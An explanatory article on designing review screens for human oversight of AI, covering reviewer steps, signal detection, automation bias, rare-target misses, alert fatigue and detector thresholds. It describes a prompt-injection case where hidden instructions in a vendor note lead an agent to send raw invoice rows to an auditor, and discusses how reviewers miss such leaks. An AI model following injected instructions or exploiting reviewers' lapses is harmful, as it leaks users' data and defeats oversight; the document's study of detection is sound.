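# Designing review screens for human oversight of AI: how much information to show, and which

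## What a reviewer of AI work does and what the screen has to supply

In human oversight of AI, people check what an AI system has produced or is about to do, and step in when something is wrong. A radiologist corrects a report that an image-analysis program drafted. A lecturer checks the marks that a language model gave to exam answers. An office worker uses a pop-up to allow or block a message from an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks by itself using tools such as email and file storage. Organisations use such checks to catch errors that technical safeguards miss, and the European Union's AI Act requires them for systems it classes as high-risk.

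The reviewer is the person who checks the AI's work. The review screen is everything the reviewer can see and operate while deciding, from a two-button approval prompt to a wall of dashboards. An intervention is anything the reviewer does that changes the outcome: rejecting, editing, pausing, undoing, or escalating, which means handing the case to someone with more authority or knowledge.

*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) defines oversight as effective when the people in charge can detect bad outputs and malfunctions, and they intervene appropriately to prevent the damage. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) treats reliable error detection as crucial to effective oversight, and counts unfair outputs as errors alongside inaccurate ones.

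Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, set four conditions that the reviewer has to meet. Causal power means that the reviewer can take some action that would avert the harm. A broken stop button is what they call a pseudo-option, because pressing it changes nothing. Epistemic access means knowing enough to see the risk coming and to pick the right action. The reviewer also needs self-control, which exhaustion or a job too dull to concentrate on can take away. The last condition is fitting intentions, since a person who doesn't care about the risk won't reduce it. Screen design most directly affects causal power and epistemic access, though a tiresome screen will also weaken self-control.

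In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) instead judge effectiveness by whether harms become less likely and less severe. A designer can use both approaches, checking the four conditions before launch and measuring harms afterwards, which is the only way to tell whether the review achieved anything.

### The steps of a review

Gaube and colleagues describe oversight as a feedback loop. The reviewer monitors the system, assesses the risk, decides and intervenes, which changes what there is to monitor next. When designing a screen, it helps to divide the loop into five steps (notice, understand, judge, act, and learn the result) because the reviewer needs different information at each.

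*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a case that shows the difference. A user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the outside auditor only summary totals. An attacker has hidden instructions in a vendor's note, and they lead the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks for permission to send the file to the auditor. The user has approved both the tool and the recipient, and the file name looks ordinary.

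To notice the problem, the reviewer needs a cue that this request deserves a closer look. The cue has to appear on the screen early enough to be useful and stand out from what surrounds it. The bare request contains no such cue. To understand the request, the reviewer needs to know what is in the file and where it came from, which is recorded in the trace, the record of the steps the agent took. To judge the request, the reviewer needs a standard, which here is the user's original restriction in the user's own words, and some idea of how much damage a leak would do.

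To act, the reviewer needs to know things that designers can easily overlook, such as whether refusing cancels the whole job or only this message, whether anyone can recall the email afterwards, and whether the reviewer can tell the agent to rebuild the file with totals only. The final step, learning the result, needs information that doesn't exist when the reviewer decides. A bad action that the reviewer missed may lead to a complaint weeks later, but the mistake of refusing a good action may never be noticed, because nobody sees what would have happened. Someone therefore has to go back, check, and report to the reviewer.

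Reviewers can manage some of these steps and fail at the next. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, had 36 people complete Python programming tasks with a coding agent. In a third of the tasks the agent's code contained a defect that the automatic checks did not expose. These were seeded cases, meaning cases with a known error that a tester plants to find out whether reviewers catch it. Of the 71 seeded tasks with a usable outcome:

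- in 65, participants did something beyond the mandatory check;
- in 40, they examined a risk specific to the task;
- in 35, that produced evidence capable of exposing the defect;
- in 30, they recognised the defect;
- in 26, they went on to fix it.

They fixed two more by other routes, for a total of 28. One task shows how specific a useful check had to be. The agent's billing code ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge might not have revealed the error, but entering a charge and an equal refund would have, because the balance should then be zero.

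The biggest drop, from 65 to 40, is between checking something and checking something relevant. Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that a screen listing the requirements the passing checks had not covered might help, but they did not test this. Their participants seldom felt that anything was missing. In 34 of the 43 tasks where the defect survived, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5.

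In the same experiment, participants saw halfway through how their first three solutions had fared. They fixed 10 of 36 defects before this feedback and 18 of 35 after it, while their confidence ratings barely changed. Everyone received the feedback, so practice could account for part of the gain.

### Four settings with different time limits

Approving an agent's next action is usually the quickest kind of review. The agent is waiting, and the action may be hard to undo. Hossain and colleagues asked 80 volunteers to approve or deny agent requests, and the median decision took between 16 and 39 seconds, depending on the screen. The reviewer has to take in everything needed for the first four steps within that time.

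Someone who decides a case on an AI recommendation often has more time, and can form an opinion of the case without the AI. A judge with a defendant's file and a computed risk of reoffending could reach a view from the file alone. Time limits vary, since a hiring decision can wait a day but an emergency clinician looking for bleeding in a head scan has to move quickly. The screen needs to show the case material as well as the recommendation, or the reviewer has nothing to check the recommendation against.

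Auditing finished work means inspecting something complete, such as a piece of code or a batch of marked exams, before or after it goes into use. The auditor can open it, test it and come back to it, but time still matters. Dissanayake and colleagues' participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they recognised the defect and 5.8 minutes where they missed it. An auditor with a large batch also needs help choosing which items to check. Faas and colleagues gave domain experts 20 minutes to check 82 exam answers that an AI had marked, which allows under 15 seconds per answer if they read them all. Participants often tried to do so, and found it ineffective and frustrating.

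Gaube and colleagues use the term systemic oversight for watching totals on a dashboard over days or weeks. It reveals problems that no single case shows, such as accuracy that slips over time. In *Challenges of Human Oversight*, the report of a 2025 research seminar, Langer, Dachselt and colleagues make the same distinction for a platform that matches applicants to jobs, where one unsuitable match is visible by itself but long-term discrimination against a group shows only in the aggregate. The person watching totals retrains the system or restricts its use rather than overturning single decisions. A radiologist may do both kinds of oversight, correcting today's report and passing on the pattern of errors to whoever maintains the tool, but she can't tell from the weekly error rate whether the scan in front of her is one of the errors.

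### Metric noise and missing rationale

Screens commonly fail reviewers in two ways. The first is metric noise, which means numbers or alerts that do not help the reviewer tell a good case from a bad one. Suppose a bank employee checks outgoing payments on a screen with forty fields for each payment, including the model's version number, its processing time and three amber badges that light up on nine payments out of ten. The employee could easily miss the useful fact in row 31, that the payee opened the receiving account yesterday.

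Missing rationale means the screen omits the facts or reasons the reviewer needs to judge a score, recommendation or request. Suppose a benefits officer sees only a claimant's name, the words "fraud risk 82" and two buttons. The officer can't tell what the score is based on, or whether the claimant has already sent a document that would settle the matter.

A screen can show too much information and too little at the same time, so a designer can't simply aim for a middle amount. The President's Commission that investigated the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant found that more than 100 alarms went off in the first few minutes, and that the control room had no system for suppressing the unimportant ones. Meanwhile, coolant was escaping through a relief valve that had failed to close. The panel had a light for this valve, but according to the Commission, it showed only that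 the signal to close had been sent, and the operators took it to mean that the valve had closed. Another general alarm would have added to the noise, while a light that tracked the valve's actual position would have shown the operators that it was still open. Either would have added one item to the panel, so a designer can learn little about a panel's usefulness from the number of items on it.

The kind of information matters, and for AI systems it is important to distinguish evidence from explanation. Evidence is material the reviewer can check independently of the AI's opinion, such as a source document or a recorded event. An explanation is the AI's own account of why it reached a result, which may not match how it actually did. In the invoice case, a message from the agent that it is "sending the report you asked for" would lengthen the prompt without giving the reviewer anything to check.

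Arrangement matters too, though the evidence for this is weaker. Hossain and colleagues divided their 80 volunteers among four screens, and each volunteer decided on 12 requests, half of them harmful. Participants who saw only a short description of the action approved 55.0% of the harmful requests. Those who also saw the action's exact details approved 43.3%, and those who saw the user's original instructions and a full log in time order as well approved 32.5%. The fourth screen held the same facts as the log, but it linked the relevant events and stated their combined effect just above the buttons, for example that the agent was about to send an attachment that came from raw invoice rows. Participants who used this screen approved 24.2%.

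So most of the improvement came from supplying facts. The final step changed only the arrangement, and its estimated effect was 7.9 percentage points fewer unsafe approvals. The 95% credible interval (the range with a 95% probability of containing the true value, under the statistical model) ran from 19.7 points fewer to 3.8 points more. With 20 people per screen, rearranging may have had no effect on approvals. It seemed to save time, as the median decision took 33 seconds, compared with 39 with the log.

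### Counting the errors

If an agent carries out 1,000 actions a day and 10 are harmful, the base rate, the share of all cases that are bad, is 1%. When a reviewer approves or refuses each action, there are four possible outcomes. The counts below assume the reviewer does exactly as well as Hossain and colleagues' participants did with the time-ordered log.

| | Reviewer approves | Reviewer refuses |
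| --- | --- | --- |
| Harmful action (10 a day) | Miss: about 3 | Correct refusal: about 7 |
| Harmless action (990 a day) | Correct approval: about 866 | False alarm: about 124 |

A miss is a bad case let through, and a false alarm is a good case flagged or refused. The same table works for an automatic monitor that flags actions for human review. The unsafe approval rate is the share of bad cases that reviewers approve, here 32.5%. The legitimate approval rate is the share of good cases they approve, here 87.5%. Neither rate means much alone, because a reviewer who refuses everything has an unsafe approval rate of 0%. Overall accuracy is an even worse guide. The reviewer in the table is right about 87% of the time, but one who approved all 1,000 actions unread would be right 99% of the time without stopping any of the bad ones.

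The base rate also changes how often a refusal is correct. In the experiment, where half the requests were harmful, 84% of refusals made with the log were correct. In the table, only about 7 of 131 refusals are correct, or one in 19, even though the reviewer's skill is the same.

Researchers who study AI-assisted decisions describe this grid in terms of reliance. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, define over-reliance as accepting incorrect AI advice, which produces misses, and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice, which produces false alarms. Appropriate reliance means accepting the AI's output when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. They point out that counting how often people agree with the AI can't measure appropriate reliance, because a person can score well by accepting an accurate system's advice without judging it.

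A fall in misses can have two causes, which signal detection theory separates. In the paper on error detection, Langer and colleagues apply the theory to oversight: sensitivity is how well people detect errors, and response bias is how readily they report one on given evidence. The usual index of sensitivity is

d′ = z(share of bad cases refused) − z(share of good cases refused),

where z converts a share into a distance on the normal curve. The pooled counts from Hossain and colleagues give a d′ of roughly 1.26 for the short description, 1.60 for the log and 1.77 for the rearranged screen. Participants also grew more suspicious, refusing 8% of harmless requests on the first of these screens and 14% on the last. Under the theory's standard assumptions, suspicion alone would have left d′ where it was.

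This assumes that someone can say which cases are bad. That is easy enough with a leaked file, but Langer and colleagues note that somebody has to choose a standard of fairness before anyone can call a case unfair. A different standard moves cases from one row of the table to the other.

The counts in the table are probably too favourable for real work. At the log's median pace, 1,000 decisions would take close to eleven hours, and about one request in a hundred would be harmful, instead of one in two. Long runs of harmless requests can lead to approval fatigue, a decline in attention from being asked to approve many things that are nearly all fine. They can also lead to automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated recommendation without enough checking or to overlook what the machine did not flag.

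## How people behave when they check a machine that is usually right

Much of what researchers know about how people check reliable machines comes from human factors, the study of how people work with equipment, and much of it is older than modern AI. Later work keeps returning to an argument Bainbridge made in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which was mainly about industrial plants where computers had taken over routine control.

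Bainbridge argued that a designer who thinks operators are unreliable will automate as much as possible and leave people whatever the designer couldn't work out how to automate. The two jobs that usually remain are checking that the automatic system works and taking over when it doesn't. Taking over requires skills that fade without use. An experienced operator moves a process to a new level with a few smooth adjustments, while a novice overshoots and has to correct. An expert who has only been watching may have slipped back to a novice's level of skill by the time they have to take over, when something has already gone wrong and the job is harder than usual.

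The watcher also lacks an up-to-date understanding of what the plant is doing. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. Someone who has to step in without warning must make decisions with very little information.

Bainbridge cited experiments in which even highly motivated people could keep their visual attention on a source for only about half an hour when little was happening. An alarm can alert operators to problems, but somebody still has to notice if the alarm fails. Making operators keep a log doesn't ensure that they pay attention, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

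Bainbridge called checking the computer's decisions an impossible task for the operator. The plant installed the computer because it makes these decisions better than the operator, and then asked the operator to check them. The operator can't follow each decision in real time and can judge only whether the results look acceptable. If human judgment wasn't good enough for the job, it is unclear whose decision should stand when the operator and the computer disagree.

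Her points about knowledge and current awareness also apply to approving an email, though her point about hand control has no obvious counterpart there. A benefits officer who only approves a computer's decisions gets little practice at working out claims herself, and she knows little about the claim on the screen until she opens the file.

Later researchers called this the out-of-the-loop problem. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, describe it as the loss of situation awareness when people go from taking part to passively receiving information. The human-factors researcher Mica Endsley divided situation awareness into three levels: perceiving the relevant facts, comprehending what they mean together, and projecting what will happen next. In the invoice case from the previous section, a reviewer with full situation awareness perceives that the agent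 wants to send report.csv, comprehends that the file holds raw invoice rows, and projects that the auditor will have them as soon as the message is sent. A reviewer who reaches only the first level could still approve the leak.

### Obeying wrong instructions and missing silent failures

In the 1990s the psychologist Linda Skitka, working with Kathleen Mosier at NASA, distinguished two errors people make with automated aids. A commission error is following a wrong instruction without checking it, or despite contrary information. An omission error is failing to notice a problem because the aid didn't announce it.

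In *Automation*, Skitka reports an experiment in which 80 students each flew eight simulated flights of a little over eight minutes on a desktop computer. They steered with a joystick while watching a map and a set of gauges, and pressed a button when a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point. Half of the students had an aid that announced these events, with instructions on what to press. The experimenters warned this group that the aid could be wrong but that the gauges and map never were. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on six others.

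Participants with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six silent events, compared with 0.18 for those without it. Aided participants also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, even though the same screen showed a correct gauge or map. On the 88 events that the aid handled correctly, they did better than the unaided group, with 83 correct responses compared with 72.

Participants underestimated the aid, guessing on average that it announced 81% of events when it actually announced 94%. So a general belief that the system makes mistakes was not enough to make people catch them. Participants who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the gauges and the map made more errors of both kinds, which suggests that they relied on it to do the monitoring.

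Skitka then tested several remedies on 144 students, who worked alone or in pairs. Showing half the crews the word "Verify" beside every instruction from the aid made no measurable difference. Adding a second person didn't either, but the co-pilots also had multiplication problems to solve, so they had little time to watch. Telling participants that they must verify every instruction didn't significantly help. Explaining the two kinds of error did, cutting commission errors from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six. None of the remedies reduced omission errors, which averaged 1.85.

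This suggests that adding a reminder to a review screen is unlikely to fix it. It also suggests that omission errors are harder to prevent. When the machine fails silently, the person has no reason to look at one gauge rather than another, whereas a wrong instruction at least directs them to a gauge they could check.

### Steady reliability and rare targets

In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had forty people steer and manage fuel in a flight simulator for four half-hour sessions while an automatic routine monitored for malfunctions. For some participants, the routine caught a constant share of malfunctions, either low or high, while for others the share alternated between low and high every ten minutes. Participants with the constant routine were substantially worse at noticing the malfunctions it missed. That group included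 people whose routine was consistently poor, so how closely people check may depend on a routine's predictability as well as its accuracy.

Making a machine fail more often to keep people alert would be a mistake. Bainbridge considered the idea and rejected it because operators would stop trusting the machine.

Complacency is paying too little attention to an automated process, often because other work needs that attention, as when an office worker stops opening the agent's log. Automation bias affects decisions made with an automated aid. A worker shows it by opening the log, seeing the raw invoice rows and approving the request anyway because the agent rated it as safe. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, treat the two as overlapping, with attention central to both. The worker who opened the log, for example, may have looked at the rows without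 taking them in.

Their review found complacency and automation bias in experts as well as beginners. It concluded that simple practice does not overcome complacency, and that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. Skitka's training result is consistent with the second conclusion if "prevent" means "eliminate". The students who had learned about the errors made a third fewer commission errors than those with ordinary training, but still followed 43% of the wrong instructions.

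People are more likely to miss a target when targets are rare, even when they have no machine to rely on. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, had people look for a tool among overlapping, semi-transparent photographs. Participants missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when one picture in a hundred did. They were also much faster to say a picture had no tool when tools were rare, so they seem to have learned to give up sooner.

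Some of these misses may happen because people in a rhythm of answering "no" press the wrong key. Letting people correct their last answer can remove the effect with simple displays, but it does not with realistic x-ray images of luggage.

How often people miss a target depends partly on how rare that kind of target is. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes data from a game in which players looked for 78 kinds of forbidden item. They spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. A reviewer who often catches wrong totals could therefore be poor at catching a type of leak that happens twice a year.

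*Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts by Wolfe's group to reduce misses of rare targets, including pairing up searchers and forcing them to slow down. Only inserting bursts of frequent targets with feedback worked. It also raised false alarms, so at least part of the gain may have come from searchers becoming more willing to report a target rather than better at detecting one.

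### Professionals who receive wrong AI advice

In the best-known medical experiment, from 2023, Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The researchers had written the suggestions themselves and made 12 of the last 40 wrong. Wrong suggestions lowered accuracy even among very experienced readers, though much less than among inexperienced ones. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 82.3% with a correct suggestion to 45.5% with a wrong one among very experienced readers, and from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers.

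In a pilot study from July 2026, Adnan Taib, Yan Chen and colleagues at the University of Nottingham had ten mammography readers interpret cases unaided, then again six weeks later with a commercial AI tool. The final test set had 60 cases. In the 14 cases where the AI missed cancers, the median reader found 71% of them unaided and 39% with the AI's output on the screen, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. The additional misses are omission errors of the kind Skitka measured.

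The readers' eye movements also changed slightly. On the cancers that the AI had missed, they made 0.44 fixations (pauses of the gaze) per second with the AI and 0.47 without it, and each fixation lasted 0.54 seconds instead of 0.56. Taib and colleagues take this as a sign of reduced search effort. But the changes are tiny compared with a fall of 32 percentage points, so perhaps readers looked at many of these cancers and dismissed them.

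False flags did not mislead the readers in the same way. Among 14 healthy cases that the AI had wrongly marked, the median reader correctly cleared 21% alone and 39% with the AI. One possible reason is that the AI's low scores reassured them. On one normal mammogram, the AI marked three areas but scored them only 35, 35 and 10 out of 100. Six of the ten readers marked something suspicious on it when working alone, and two did with the AI. *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) lists the study's limitations, including the use of one vendor's software and readers with little experience of working with AI.

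Doctors trained in AI can also accept bad advice from a chatbot. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial that ran in Pakistan from June to August 2025. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, the trial included 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy. They worked through six invented cases and could consult ChatGPT, which about 70% did. One group received error-free suggestions, and the other received suggestions in which the researchers had planted serious errors. The second group scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning.

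The medical newsletter AI-Rx reports a loss of 14 to 18 percentage points for AI-trained physicians, apparently from this trial. That figure compares performance with bad advice to performance with good advice. It includes any benefit from the good advice, so it overstates how much worse doctors did with bad advice than they would have done unaided.

Other recent results look much milder. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in a sample, first alone and then with AI advice. They also judged whether the sample was above a 25% threshold. In 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%, wrong advice led them to change a correct judgment to an incorrect one. In another 29, correct advice led them to correct a wrong judgment. Time pressure did not change the 7% rate but seemed to make the resulting errors larger.

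The 7% is much lower than Dratsch's figures, but the two are not directly comparable. The pathology study's 7% is a share of all assessments, including those where the AI was right and could not have misled anyone. Dratsch's figures cover only the cases where the suggestion was wrong. The pathologists had also formed an opinion before they saw the AI's, which may have protected them.

People also reject correct advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared cadets at West Point, the US military academy, with members of the public. The cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of trials and the public did in 9%, but both groups rejected correct advice more often than that. The study measured only commission errors, so it could not show what people overlook when the AI gives no advice.

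*AI Helps Radiologists Spot More Lesions in Mammograms* (2025), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America, reports a study in which AI support improved radiologists' accuracy at detecting breast cancer. The Nottingham figures concern cases where the AI failed, so they don't show that AI advice makes professionals worse overall. How much harm those failures do in practice depends on how often they happen.

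### What human-AI teams do better than

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023 and made two comparisons. People often cite only one of them, as evidence that teams of humans and AI perform badly.

On average, the human-AI teams did better than humans alone by 0.64 standard deviations. But they did worse than whichever was better alone, the human or the AI, by 0.23 standard deviations (Hedges' g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval from −0.39 to −0.07).

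It mattered a great deal who the better partner was. Where humans alone beat the AI alone, the team beat both, by 0.46 standard deviations over the better one. Where the AI was stronger, the team fell 0.54 below the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with one earlier set of experiments that used the same design for different tasks:

| Task | AI alone | Human alone | Together |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
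| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Classifying bird images | 73% | 81% | 90% |

People who are good at a task also seem to be good at telling when to overrule the AI, while people who are bad at the task seem to overrule the AI in the wrong cases.

The experiments apply fairly well to reviewing recommendations, since a human made the final decision in more than 95% of the systems. They apply less well to approving an agent's actions, where average accuracy is a poor measure because one missed disaster can outweigh a thousand correct approvals. The results also varied greatly between experiments. The data end in mid-2023, and AI systems have improved so much since then that many more reviewers today are probably in the same position as the people judging hotel reviews.

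### Whether using agents wears down the reviewer

Mitchell and colleagues argue that AI agents make Bainbridge's problem worse. People using an agent must approve its actions, check its choices and foresee the consequences while pursuing their own goal. The agent produces plans, tool calls and text faster than anyone can read them, so people take shortcuts, such as assuming that an agent will do what its plan says or that code is correct because it passes its tests. Overseeing the agent also gives them less practice at the underlying work, which they need to recognise mistakes.

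Mitchell and colleagues suggest that reviewers' approvals could make later reviews harder, through a feedback loop that Bainbridge's plants didn't have. Developers commonly train AI models on human feedback, and may treat approvals as a sign of success. If tired reviewers approve whatever reads smoothly, training on those approvals would reward confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim, which would make the next round of review even harder. Mitchell and colleagues do not demonstrate this loop in a deployed system.

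They consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, just as people adapted to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, while an agent asks the user to authorise actions when a plan is already under way. They argue that better logs and explanations won't solve the problem, because these tools depend on the same attention and judgment that heavy use of agents erodes. They also reject the idea that better-aligned models will soon make oversight unnecessary, because it relies on advances that nobody has demonstrated.

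The first reply seems right about the difference in workload, but it doesn't show that people fail to adapt. The paper is a position paper, and its evidence specific to agents relies largely on self-reports and early studies. There is much better evidence for short-term lapses than for long-term loss of skill. Showing that oversight makes reviewers worse at their job would require following them for months and measuring whether they catch fewer errors than they used to.

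### When relying on the machine is reasonable

Some of what researchers count as bias may be a sensible use of limited attention. In Skitka's study, the students with the aid responded correctly to 88.67 events out of 100, compared with 83.68 for those without it. Someone who always followed the aid would have scored 88. By using their own judgment, the students caught 5.6 of the aid's 12 failures but got about 5 of its 88 correct calls wrong, so their checking gained them less than one event.

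A simple calculation shows when checking is worth it. Let p be the base rate of bad cases, h the share of them that the reviewer catches, and f the share of good cases that the reviewer wrongly refuses. Let L be the cost of letting a bad case through, F the cost of refusing a good one, and c the cost of the reviewer's time per case. Compared with approving everything, review pays when

p × h × L > (1 − p) × f × F + c.

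In the earlier example of 1,000 agent actions a day, p = 0.01, h = 0.675 and f = 0.125, so review is worthwhile only if L exceeds about 18F + 148c. If a harmful email does only ten times as much damage as wrongly blocking a harmless one, the organisation would do better to approve everything. Review is easily worthwhile if the email would expose a whole customer database.

The calculation is different for the reviewer, who bears c on every case but may never bear any of L. Skimming can therefore be reasonable for the reviewer but bad for the organisation.

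This defence supports trusting the machine in general, but not ignoring a gauge that plainly contradicts it. It also depends on the reviewer knowing roughly how reliable the machine is on the kind of case at hand. A radiologist who relies on a tool because it finds most cancers has no good reason to rely on it for the kind it tends to miss, but she may not know which kind that is.

### How far the laboratory results carry

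The classic experiments on automated aids and complacency used flight simulations, in which steering competed with monitoring for participants' attention. Their findings probably apply better to someone who approves an agent's requests while writing a report than to a judge who reads a defendant's file without hurry, because the judge has no second task competing for attention.

Wolfe's participants searched pictures, as radiologists and baggage screeners do, so the result applies to people reading written requests only by analogy. Someone who has approved 300 harmless requests will probably read the next one faster, but rarity may not affect readers as strongly as it affected Wolfe's participants, whose miss rate rose from 7% to 30%.

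People may also be less prone to automation bias when they are doing a familiar job. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found that much of the evidence for this bias came from paid online workers doing tasks in which they had no stake, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. Studies of experts doing realistic versions of their own work found much weaker bias or none.

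The mammography experiments are an exception, since those radiologists were doing their own job and the effects were large. In the Nottingham pilot, the images that the AI got wrong were hard ones. The readers working alone had missed 29% of the cancers that the AI also missed, and had wrongly suspected most of the healthy cases that it wrongly flagged. This difficulty may explain some of the effect, because people have more reason to rely on advice when they are unsure.

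The error rates in these trials were also artificial. Dratsch and colleagues made 30% of the later suggestions wrong, and the AI was wrong on 28 of the 60 cases in the Nottingham test set. Readers who notice that many errors might become warier than they would be at work. If so, the trials understate the problem, as the experiments on constant reliability and rare targets also suggest.

Accountability could instead make people check more carefully. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that the size and persistence of automation bias appear to vary with accountability, the task and the interface. The physicians in Pakistan were diagnosing invented patients, and the Nottingham readers were looking at old mammograms whose outcomes the researchers already knew. Doctors who would have to explain a missed cancer to the patient may look harder than either group did.

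## Deciding how many cases to send to a reviewer

Reviewers have limited time and attention, so a designer has to decide how many cases a reviewer can check properly in a day, then choose which ones to send. Sending every case can leave the reviewer so rushed that more bad cases get through.

Consider again the agent that carries out 1,000 actions a day, 10 of them harmful. Suppose an automatic detector catches 90% of the harmful actions and wrongly flags 10% of the harmless ones. It sends the reviewer 9 harmful actions and 99 harmless ones, so only about 8% of the 108 flags are real. In general, the share of flags that are real is

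p × s / (p × s + (1 − p) × w),

where p is the base rate, s is the share of harmful actions that the detector flags, and w is the share of harmless actions that it flags. Harmless actions are so common here that even a small w produces more false flags than real ones.

At 30 seconds per flag, about the pace of Hossain and colleagues' volunteers, the reviewer needs 54 minutes a day to get through the flags. At three minutes per flag, which might allow time to open an attachment and read the log, the same flags take 5.4 hours.

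### Moving the threshold

Most detectors give each action a score and flag it if the score passes a threshold. A higher threshold produces fewer false flags but misses more harmful actions. The table shows this trade-off for the example detector, assuming that the scores of harmful and harmless actions follow two normal curves of equal width.

| Harmless actions flagged | Harmful actions caught, of 10 | False flags a day | Share of flags that are real | Review time at 30 seconds | Review time at 3 minutes |
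| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 5.9 | 10 | 37% | 8 minutes | 48 minutes |
| 5% | 8.2 | 50 | 14% | 29 minutes | 2.9 hours |
| 10% | 9.0 | 99 | 8% | 54 minutes | 5.4 hours |
| 20% | 9.6 | 198 | 5% | 1.7 hours | 10.4 hours |

Allowing 198 false flags a day instead of 99 catches about 0.6 more harmful actions and adds five hours of review at the slower pace. Only about one in 170 of the added flags marks a harmful action. This is a lower rate than picking actions at random would give, because the detector has already flagged the most suspicious ones.

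A designer should therefore judge a lower threshold by the flags it adds. The earlier inequality for when review is worthwhile also applies to a group of flags, if p is the share of flagged actions in that group that are bad. With reviewers as accurate as those who saw Hossain and colleagues' log, checking the original 108 flags is worthwhile if the loss from a harmful action exceeds about 2F + 18c, where F is the loss from refusing a good action and c is the cost of the reviewer's time per case. Checking the extra 100 flags is worthwhile only if the loss from a harmful action exceeds about 32F + 257c.

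The reviewer's available time can also determine the threshold. A reviewer with two hours a day can give 40 flags three minutes each. With the threshold set to send only 40, the detector would flag 3.3% of harmless actions and catch about 7.6 of the 10 harmful ones. The reviewer could instead receive all 108 flags, nine of them real, and spend 67 seconds on each. If hurrying reduces the reviewer's catch rate by more than about 15% of its unhurried level, the reviewer will stop more harm with the shorter list.

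### What frequent false alarms do

When a doctor prescribes a drug, hospital software may warn that it interacts with another drug the patient takes, and the doctor can override the warning. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari, 2023) found that physicians at one Saudi hospital overrode 92.2% of 7,098 such alerts in 2020. *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* reports override rates of 49% to 96% across health systems.

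Doctors who override an alert may still follow its advice. At the Saudi hospital, the two most common reasons doctors gave for overriding were that they would monitor the patient as recommended (33%) or adjust the dose as recommended (27.1%). If those reasons were accurate, doctors followed at least some of the advice in most overrides. But a doctor in a hurry may pick any reason that closes the window.

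Alert fatigue occurs when people respond less to alerts after receiving too many. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* warns that false alarms can make overriding a habit, so that clinicians also dismiss the alerts that matter. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* covers 48 studies of patient-monitor alerts, 30 of which found mainly negative effects. Some staff ignored alarms, including ones that could have meant a patient was deteriorating, and some deliberately switched them off.

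Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, tested two explanations for alert fatigue: overload, where clinicians have too much to do to pick out the informative alerts, and desensitisation (or habituation), where they respond less to an alert because they have seen it many times. *Pharmacists' Perceptions on Safety Alerts of the Drug Utilization Review (DUR)* reports that acceptance fell by about 30% with each additional alert in a patient visit, and by 10% with a 5% rise in repeated alerts. Ancker and colleagues found no evidence that newly introduced alerts lost their effect over time, although simple desensitisation predicts that they would. So it may help more to stop repeating an alert about the same patient than to keep changing how the alert looks.

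ISA-18.2, an American standard for alarms in process plants such as refineries, suggests that one operator can handle about six alarms an hour comfortably and about twelve at most over long periods. More than ten in ten minutes counts as a flood. Over an eight-hour day, the example detector's 108 flags come to 13.5 an hour, which is above the manageable rate.

Britain's Health and Safety Executive found that in the last 11 minutes before the 1994 explosion at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, two operators had to recognise, acknowledge and act on 275 alarms, or one every 2.4 seconds. It also found that the plant had prioritised its alarms poorly. Liquid hydrocarbons were filling a vessel whose outlet valve had shut, although the control system showed the valve as open. The explosion and fire injured 26 people.

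But people don't ignore every kind of frequent warning. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) analysed more than 25 million security warnings in Chrome and Firefox. Chrome users clicked through about 70% of warnings about a website's security certificate, which often come from a harmless misconfiguration, but only about a quarter of warnings about malware and phishing. Firefox users clicked through a third of certificate warnings. Firefox could save a user's exception for a site and so show fewer repeat warnings, which may explain part of the difference, but the two browsers' warnings also looked different.

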